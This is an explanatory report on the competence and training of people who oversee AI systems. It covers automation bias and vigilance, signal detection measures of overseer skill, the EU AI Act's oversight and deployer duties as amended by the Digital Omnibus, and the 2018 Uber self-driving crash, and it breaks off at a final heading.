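# Skills and training of the people who oversee AI systems

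## What overseers of AI systems have to do

Human oversight of an AI system is deliberate monitoring by people who can intervene to reduce the harm the system may do. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act places duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it. The skills overseers need vary a great deal. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), overseeing an autonomous vehicle may take vigilance over long periods, while overseeing an AI that assesses job applicants or borrowers may instead call for training in ethical and moral reasoning.

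*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight, defines the work broadly. One or more people monitor the operation and output of an AI system used for a specific task, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law gives them reason to. Oversight has to be deliberate, so an organisation must assign people to it and train them. An overseer's assigned job is to monitor the system and to correct, override or stop it, which excludes an employee who happens to notice a strange output. An overseer can also be a user of the system, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic AI and reports its errors.

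Overseeing a task is different from doing it, but people asked to oversee a task can end up doing it themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which domain experts were asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most of them set out to grade every test by hand and compare their marks with the AI's. The groups also proposed a more selective approach, in which overseers learn where the AI is strong and weak, then concentrate on tests with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and cases where too few points would make a student fail.

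Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results, that is, by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They distinguish three levels, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover.** The overseer takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and must know the situation well enough to do so safely.
- **Error detection.** The overseer recognises an inadequate output and decides whether to override it.
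- **Synergy.** The overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone, up to the point where person and AI together do better than either would alone.

Synergy is the hardest to achieve because overseers add errors of their own whenever they override a correct output. It is disputed whether ordinary oversight achieves it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, report that critics see no evidence that people and machines can reliably be combined in this way, but also cite cases in which operators caught a system's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which regulates privacy in the EU's own institutions, warns that merely putting a human into the process is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

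### Three layers of oversight in one hiring system

One person can rarely do all of this. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight tracks the system's behaviour across many cases and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

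Their hiring example shows how much the necessary competences differ. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. The AI transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent, using a module trained on 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor audio is known to make the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and their scores can drop as a result.

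Suppose such an applicant records the interview on a bad microphone. The real-time overseer, a hiring manager, has a tool that warns of poor audio and high word error rates. The manager must recognise that the AI's score deserves no weight and be able to assess the applicant without it, which takes ordinary skill in selecting staff as well as some knowledge of the AI. But the manager cannot see the pattern across applicants, because a single low score looks like a weak candidate.

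The systemic overseer is a technician who does aggregate monitoring, which means checking an AI system's results over many cases, where discrimination becomes visible. The technician watches a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures for shifts in the ratings of particular groups. The technician does not need to be good at interviewing, but has to know when a number is out of bounds, and can stop the evaluation module. A compliance officer then has to judge whether the reported gap really is a matter of fairness, which takes knowledge of how AI systems can discriminate. The officer can also halt the module and propose remedies.

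Each layer of oversight depends on reports from the others, so overseers need communication skills. The hiring case also revealed a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

Sterz and colleagues define human oversight more narrowly. They count monitoring a system's overall performance as a separate duty that an overseer may also have. The wider definition is more useful for deciding whom to train and in what, because a deployer that trained only its hiring managers would have nobody to notice if one group's scores were falling.

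### What an overseer needs, and who can supply it

Sterz and colleagues ask what must be true of an overseer for the oversight to work, and arrive at four conditions.

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference. The overseer of a factory robot has it if the stop button works.
- **Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation, the risk and the possible remedies. An experienced physician is more likely to have it when a diagnostic system gets a case wrong.
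- **Self-control** is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through. Someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles loses it if the work is so dull that their mind cannot help wandering.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist overseer who overrides a university admission system whenever it ranks people of colour highly fails on this condition alone.

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account in which the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. An overseer who had no real means of preventing a harm was therefore not morally responsible for it, even if the employer assigned that responsibility in the job description.

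Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes the four conditions easier to meet, rather than as a condition itself. They think training could in principle help with all four. It can teach people how a system fails, how to notice that their own attention is slipping, what actions they can take and what the job is for. Seeing a system's errors during training can make people better at spotting such errors later. But the evidence that training helps is inconsistent, and Sterz and colleagues say their account of which factors affect which conditions still needs considerable empirical research.

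Training most directly improves epistemic access. Causal power depends mainly on the provider, who must build in a way to intervene, and the deployer, who must grant the authority and time to use it. A trained overseer with a few seconds per case may know what to look for but not have time to check. The employer also affects self-control through shift length and job design, and can undermine good intentions by setting conflicting goals. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who must both invite the best candidates and prevent unfairness, when the only available remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. Requiring a report after every override, meant to keep overseers accountable, may lead them to let a doubtful output pass because they cannot easily explain what is wrong with it.

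### How overseers go wrong

People who supervise machines tend to accept the output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. This bias grows with the machine's reliability, because it is reasonable to attend to something else when the output is nearly always right, and months without a bad consequence reinforce the habit. People can also show algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. Sterz and colleagues attribute this to too little trust in the system or too much confidence in one's own ability.

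People become worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. It can affect an overseer who has no bias for or against the machine, and telling people to pay attention does not remove the monotony that causes it. People also lose their own skill at a task after a machine has taken over much of it, though this deskilling happens more slowly. Gaube and colleagues regard it as a central dilemma, since using the AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. Overseers therefore need continuing practice beyond any initial course.

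Overseers can trust an AI system too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). This makes training difficult, because a warning against trusting the AI too much may lead people to trust it too little. A test of whether a course has improved their judgment therefore has to measure both errors.

### Telling skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, provides the two measures. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs the overseer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the overseer objects to.

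The theory assumes that every output gives the overseer some impression of wrongness, strong or weak. Impressions vary, so the correct outputs form one bell curve and the wrong outputs another, and the two overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves: how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones, whatever their readiness to object. The response criterion, c, marks where the overseer draws the line, or how much evidence of error they need before objecting. The formulas are:

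d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, with higher rates positive and lower rates negative. The value of c is positive if the overseer leans towards accepting outputs and negative if they lean towards objecting.

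Overseer A, for example, might catch 80% of errors and wrongly object to 10% of correct outputs. This gives z-values of 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1 and c is about 0.2. Overseer B might catch 95% of errors but wrongly object to 32% of correct outputs. This gives z-values of 1.64 and −0.47, so d′ is again about 2.1, while c is about −0.6. B is more suspicious than A but no more skilled, although B looks better to anyone who counts only the errors caught. A could match B's record by objecting more readily.

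Among 1,000 outputs of which 50 are wrong, A would catch 40 errors and raise 95 false alarms, while B would catch 47 or 48 errors and raise 304 false alarms. Catching seven or eight more errors may well justify 209 more false alarms if each missed error is a brain haemorrhage, but hardly if each false alarm delays someone's loan. The right criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the deployer has to decide and explain to its overseers. An overseer with greater sensitivity, by contrast, can catch more errors without raising more false alarms.

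To calculate either measure, a tester has to know which outputs are wrong. One solution is to plant errors, which means deliberately adding known mistakes to an overseer's work, for training or to measure whether the overseer catches them. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts this way as they checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct outputs. The formulas above give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so these experts were worse than A or B at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, and they tended to accept the AI's outputs. Fairness is harder to test this way because its definitions conflict and people may disagree about which outputs are wrong.

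A count of caught errors can hide how often an overseer rejects correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, not people, check another AI's restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. When the recommendations came with longer accounts of the checks supposedly behind them, the models together still caught at least 99% of the errors, but the most susceptible model rejected 96% of the correct recommendations, up from 58%.

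Training can shift people's criterion in much the same way, making them more cautious but no more discerning. *Re-examining the bad news game* tested Indian participants on true and fake headlines before and after they played Bad News, a game meant to help people recognise misinformation, and found that they became no better at telling the two apart. An earlier meta-analysis had found that players of such games mostly become more reluctant to believe headlines, including true ones, but this study found no clear overall shift of that kind.

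Training can improve people's ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute session on the flaws typical of AI-generated pictures. This was a narrow form of training in AI literacy, the general knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and how they fail. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, while c moved by a statistically insignificant 0.12 towards calling pictures fake. Overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mostly because the analysts mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. In several earlier courses, people had become better at spotting fakes but worse at recognising genuine pictures. The new course included real photographs with blemishes, so that analysts would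 learn that a flaw alone doesn't prove a picture is fake. They took the second test right after the session, so how long the gain lasts is unknown.

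## The EU AI Act's demand for competent overseers

The EU AI Act will require competent overseers for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer must then assign suitable people to oversee it, under Article 26.

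The provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as a warning about poor audio, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of low scores. Either way, the measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Some organisations have the duties of both provider and deployer. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a company can become a provider by creating an AI agent to sift CVs, or by putting its own brand on another firm's high-risk system.

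### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, listed in points (a) to (e). Each of the five depends on knowledge or skill that the overseer must already have, and the Act mostly leaves this unstated. For example, a display that marks the doubtful areas of a scan is useless to somebody who cannot read scans.

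Ability (a) is to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, which includes spotting anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. An overseer needs to know what normal output looks like, as well as the system's known weaknesses. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a smart insulin pump with a faulty sensor. The AI proposes the wrong dose, and the patient takes it without a doctor checking it. To catch the mistake, a doctor would need to know roughly what dose this patient needs and that a bad blood reading can lead to a plausible but wrong dose.

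Under (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. They need to know that the bias exists and to recognise it in their own work. For instance, a recruiter might notice that they have approved forty recommendations in a row without opening a file. The word "remain" suggests that a single warning at the start of training is not enough.

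Interpreting the output correctly, which is ability (c), takes some numeracy. Suppose a hiring system gives an applicant a score of 60. That could mean a 60% chance of doing the job well, a better result than 60% of earlier applicants, or a 60% resemblance to people the firm hired before. These readings can justify different decisions. Article 14 also mentions interpretation tools, such as a list of the factors behind a score. An overseer has to know what such a tool leaves out, or a neat explanation may make a bad score more convincing.

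Ability (d) is to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Each of these requires the overseer to reach a judgment without the AI, so deskilling directly threatens this ability. Reversing an output also requires knowledge of the organisation. For example, a loan officer who wants to undo a refusal after the letter has gone out must know who else has received the result and how to correct the record.

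The last ability, (e), is to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. The overseer must know when to stop the system and what happens next. If an insulin pump stops, for example, someone else has to manage the patient's insulin. An overseer who has never practised this handover may hesitate to press the button, or may press it and create a new danger.

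AESIA groups these abilities into understanding the system, which covers (a) and (c), and autonomy over it, which covers (b), (d) and (e). Neither heading mentions fairness, but Article 14(2) makes protecting fundamental rights one of the purposes of oversight, alongside health and safety. A hiring system that learned from a firm's past discrimination may show no anomaly or malfunction, because it is reproducing the pattern in its data, and an overseer who watched only for faults would let it run. The need for skill in recognising unfairness, which Langer and colleagues tie to training in ethical reasoning, therefore has to be inferred from the Act's purpose.

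### Competence, training, authority and support

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons" with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a second AI system that checks the first cannot fill the role. What counts as necessary depends on the system, the provider's instructions and the oversight measures the provider has specified.

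The Act does not define competence. Recital 91, part of the explanatory preamble, says that competence includes "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority". Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Recital 91 also treats training and authority as parts of competence, while the article lists them separately.

The article requires training as well as competence. A recruiter with twenty years' experience but no instruction in the system has not had the necessary training, on the ordinary meaning of the word. Someone who has attended the course but still cannot recognise a bad output lacks competence, so a certificate of attendance would be evidence of training only.

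Overseers need **authority** to use abilities (d) and (e). An overseer who needs a manager's permission for each override has little authority, particularly if the manager's targets depend on speed. The recital does not mention **support**, and the Act does not explain it. It could reasonably include enough time per case, access to the original documents, a technician to call and a colleague to take over at the end of a shift. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum number of course hours.

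Other parts of Article 26 add to what overseers have to know. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as deaths and damage. A hiring manager who discovers that a system is discriminating unlawfully may therefore have found a reportable incident, and has to know enough to report it.

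### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a more specific requirement for remote biometric identification, in which a system compares people's faces or other bodily features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception because it covers settings in which a false match could lead to an arrest.

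A simple calculation shows what the word "separately" adds. Suppose that each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and that their errors are independent. Both will then confirm 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of false matches. Now suppose that the second checker sees the first one's verdict, copies it half the time and judges independently otherwise. Both will then confirm 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 5.5%, of false matches, because the second checker catches only half as many of the first one's errors as before.

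The rule also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, two independent checkers will together confirm only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of them. Even if the checkers work strictly separately, their errors may not be independent, because the same close resemblance may fool both. Checkers therefore need skill in comparing faces, which general knowledge of AI does not supply.

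### What is in force in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Its recitals attribute the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not count on another extension.

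The Omnibus did not amend the wording of Article 14 or Article 26. It changed the date for Article 26, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* now shows the 2027 and 2028 dates above the text. Other amendments affect which overseers the two articles will cover.

- **Older systems.** The duties will not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals apply this to the type and model, not the individual copy. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 and owe no competent overseer under the Act, provided that the same model was lawfully on sale before December 2027 and has not changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
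- **Machinery.** The Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products that the Act leaves mostly to other EU laws. The Commission must write the Act's system requirements, including those on human oversight, into the machinery rules by August 2028. Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to carry over, so the duty to assign a competent overseer to a factory robot may not follow. Motor vehicles were already in this group, and the detailed qualifications for people who supervise driverless cars come from elsewhere, for example from German road traffic law.
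- **Other regulated products.** The Commission may limit Article 14 where existing product law already gives equal protection. This power does not extend to Article 26.

One duty that concerns overseers already applies, though it is weak. Article 4, on AI literacy, has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and covers AI systems of every risk level. Until July 2026 it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, and under the new text they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

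The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on smaller firms and the difficulty of fitting one strict duty to every kind of organisation. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission's original proposal would have gone further, removing the companies' duty altogether and leaving AI literacy to the Commission and the member states.

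The weaker Article 4 does not lower the standard in Article 26(2). From December 2027, a deployer will be able to employ staff with little AI literacy, but not to assign them to oversee a new high-risk hiring system if the role requires more. Until then, the Act does not require an employer using such a system to show that the people overseeing it are competent.

### What guidance says about qualifications

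Deployers have little official guidance on what "necessary competence" means. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 and on the requirements for high-risk systems. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Cypriot summary of the Commission's plans, includes guidelines on deployers' obligations among those due in 2026, but the law firm Arendt's *AI Act* page lists them under "no specific timeline".

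In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They clarify when a deployer needs an overseer but don't describe what makes a good one. They also confirm that human involvement does not affect the classification. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that this is because a person in the process does not change the system's purpose or the area in which the deployer uses it. An employer therefore cannot take a CV-sorting tool out of the high-risk category by having a recruiter approve its results.

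Under Article 27, some deployers will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems, and describe their human oversight measures in the assessment. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* opened a draft questionnaire for comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will send the results to the national authority, which could at least compare what different employers regard as adequate oversight.

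AESIA's guideline is the most detailed official guidance of the group, though it is not binding. It illustrates the requirements with the insulin pump and an automatic system for granting public aid. According to the guideline, the less control a person can exercise over a system, the more checking and governance the system needs in other ways. One of its measures is headed "Awareness. Forced error", which appears to mean planted errors. The guideline follows Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, so its main subject is not the deployer's duty to choose competent people, which is in Article 26.

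Technical standards could eventually fill some of the gap. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised European standard, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In December 2025, AESIA described it as still under development. Because it is a standard for systems, it will mainly help providers comply with Article 14. ISO/IEC 42105, an international guidance document on human oversight of AI systems, does not by itself create the legal presumption.

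Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Board, which brings together the member states, is to recommend common objectives for AI literacy that take account of European competence frameworks. The recitals give as examples a digital skills framework for citizens and an AI literacy framework for schools, neither of which was designed for someone who has to decide whether a particular credit score is wrong.

### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

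The most developed criticism of the Act's approach concerns ability (b), awareness of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and that automation bias is the only one the Act names. The European Parliament had earlier called for "meaningful human oversight based on appropriate training" to overcome automation bias, and had referred to experiments. The final text still mentions the bias but explains little of the psychology behind it.

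Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation. The provider controls the system's design, which is one cause of the bias, but not the overseer's motivation or working conditions, which are others. For example, a recruiter with 300 applications to review in one morning would probably still show automation bias, even if the provider's warning had made them aware of it.

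Awareness is also hard for a regulator to check because it is a state of mind. An overseer can pass a quiz on automation bias and still accept wrong outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore ask whether the law should regulate the risk of the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

But that would require proof of automation bias, and an overseer's agreement with the machine is not enough, because the overseer may be right to agree. A regulator would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided, which Laux and Ruschemeier think will be difficult, if not impossible, to identify for many oversight decisions.

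In hiring, for example, overreliance on AI can be hard to identify. If a recruiter follows the AI and rejects an applicant, nobody sees how that applicant would have done in the job. Experienced recruiters may also disagree, with good reasons, about who was best. With no agreed right answer, a decision that matches the AI's score could reflect either overreliance or the recruiter's own honest judgment.

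This objection is strongest against attempts to prove bias in a single decision. An investigator can learn more from many decisions, for instance that a recruiter almost never departs from the AI or spends only ten seconds on each file. Such patterns suggest bias but do not prove it, since a recruiter should usually agree with a very accurate system. Planted errors give firmer evidence, but mainly about plain mistakes such as a misread qualification.

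The best reply to the wider criticism is that vague wording lets the Act's requirements vary with the system. Article 14(4) applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 26(2) requires only what is "necessary". A doctor who oversees an insulin pump and a clerk who oversees a benefits system need different knowledge, so any single qualification would be too much for one or useless for the other. A detailed rule could also tie the law to what psychologists knew in 2024, whereas an open standard lets regulators expect more as research shows which kinds of training work.

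Laux and Ruschemeier accept part of this. They propose that harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that the detail stays out of the Act and can change. The remaining disagreement is about who supplies that detail and when. An open standard can fit each setting only if somebody works out what each setting requires. If the guidelines on Article 26 do not arrive before December 2027, deployers will work this out themselves, and they have an interest in finding that their existing staff and a short course are enough.

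### Rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires federal agencies to ensure that the people who operate their "high-impact" AI are trained and assessed, so that they can interpret its output and manage its risks. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum goes further than the AI Act, which does not expressly require anyone to assess an overseer. However, it does not bind private employers or banks, and it sets no common pass mark.

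Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. People affected by a significant decision of that kind have the right to contest it and to obtain human intervention. The Act sets no qualifications for the human involved, but anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

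A British lender therefore has a reason to argue that its loan officers' involvement is meaningful, because the special rules for automated decisions would then not apply. In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to a lender however closely its staff review the scores. But EU data protection law has a threshold similar to the British one, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on how it applies to credit scores.

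## The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver, whose job was to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take control if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Because cameras and sensors had recorded both the car and Vasquez, investigators could compare what each was doing almost second by second.

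### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
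| 5.6 | Detects her about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
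| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes the wheel | Steers left |

The car was still doing 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

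The system detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

Uber had also limited how hard the system could brake. If avoiding a collision required harder braking, the system held off braking for one second, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the safety driver took over. It gave no alert when that second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, the system slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

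The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. Earlier in the trip, Vasquez had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. She could evidently take over when prompted, but in the emergency she had to notice the danger herself.

The safety driver would probably have had time to stop the car if she had been watching the road. The NTSB calculated that the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, which put Herzberg in the area a driver would normally scan. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her. Investigators who checked the site at night found enough light to see her and nothing blocking the view.

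The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have saved Herzberg. Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

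### Training and supervision at Uber

Uber trained its safety drivers for at least three weeks, starting with company policy and manual driving. Trainees then moved to a closed course, where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. They learned the system's limitations, practised keeping their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. In the final week a mentor accompanied them on public roads and decided whether they were ready.

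Vasquez's training had therefore covered almost exactly the hazard she missed. She had since completed the test route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so she could earn it without anyone measuring how well she watched the road. The NTSB ruled out inexperience, poor knowledge of the system, fatigue and intoxication as factors in the crash.

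When she joined, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road from the driver's seat and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, it replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to the safety driver, which allowed it to run more test cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's safety drivers had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and they no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or object if they used a phone.

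Uber had a camera facing the driver in each car, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found that 18 safety drivers had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

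On the night of the crash, the safety driver looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. One glance, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

She was looking away from the road, but the NTSB and her lawyers disagreed about why. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that it had distracted her. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a company phone (Newsday, 2023).

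### Why watching is hard

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the task he devised to imitate the operators' work. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report an occasional double step. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

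Mackworth, who published his first results in 1948, also tried to prevent the decline in vigilance. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

People who monitor automated driving show a similar decline. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. They reacted more slowly as the drive went on. They also detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

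A follow-up tested 60 licensed drivers, who again did not have to steer, brake or accelerate. Rice University (2019), where some of the researchers worked, reported that drivers often failed to spot hazards the automation had missed and got worse with time. Electronics360 reported that their accuracy fell by between 7% and 21% over the 40-minute drive.

The effect also occurs in real cars. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises a study of a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac. The study compared manual driving with Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching. The decrement was larger with the automation on, although its size varied considerably between cars.

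These findings, which show that people get worse at monitoring over tens of minutes, explain only part of what happened in Tempe. Vasquez's phone began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, and she made her longest downward glance on the first lap of the route. She was distracted from the start, so monotony on that trip cannot have been the cause.

The NTSB offers a better explanation, automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it rarely fails. Like automation bias, it can build up over months. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. Vasquez had made 73 runs herself, and that experience suggested that looking away was safe.

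### Exhausted attention or too little to do?

Psychologists disagree about why detection declines during a watch. One explanation is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than it can recover. Participants in the Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton experiment rated watching the road as demanding and stressful, as this theory would predict.

The rival explanation is underload. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) describes how partial automation on a monotonous motorway leaves the driver with very little to do. The driver's mind wanders, or the driver develops passive fatigue, which is tiredness caused by inactivity. High ratings of workload and stress do not rule out underload, because forcing oneself to attend to a dull road may itself be tiring.

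The theories suggest different remedies. If attention is exhausted, the driver needs less work and more rest, but if the driver is underloaded, more activity should help. Mackworth's telephone call supports the underload theory because answering a phone is an extra demand. However, the call also interrupted the watch, and both theories can explain why short breaks help.

Giving safety drivers extra tasks can also create risks. Uber's tablet gave the driver something to do, but using it meant looking away from the road. A better task would require the driver to keep looking ahead, such as naming possible hazards aloud.

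Researchers also disagree about what changes in the observer. Hits could fall because the observer becomes less sensitive, adopts a stricter response criterion, or stops attending altogether for a while. Klein and Feltmate point out that lapses of attention are hard to separate from the other two explanations, since someone who is not attending produces neither hits nor false alarms. Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies have found consistent evidence for a stricter criterion and lapses of attention, but less consistent evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

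Practice at recognising hazards should raise sensitivity, but it doesn't help a driver who is looking at a phone. A strict criterion for intervening may come partly from the employer. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. A driver who follows that instruction will wait longer before braking, and at 45 mph the car travels 66 feet every second.

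### What training can change

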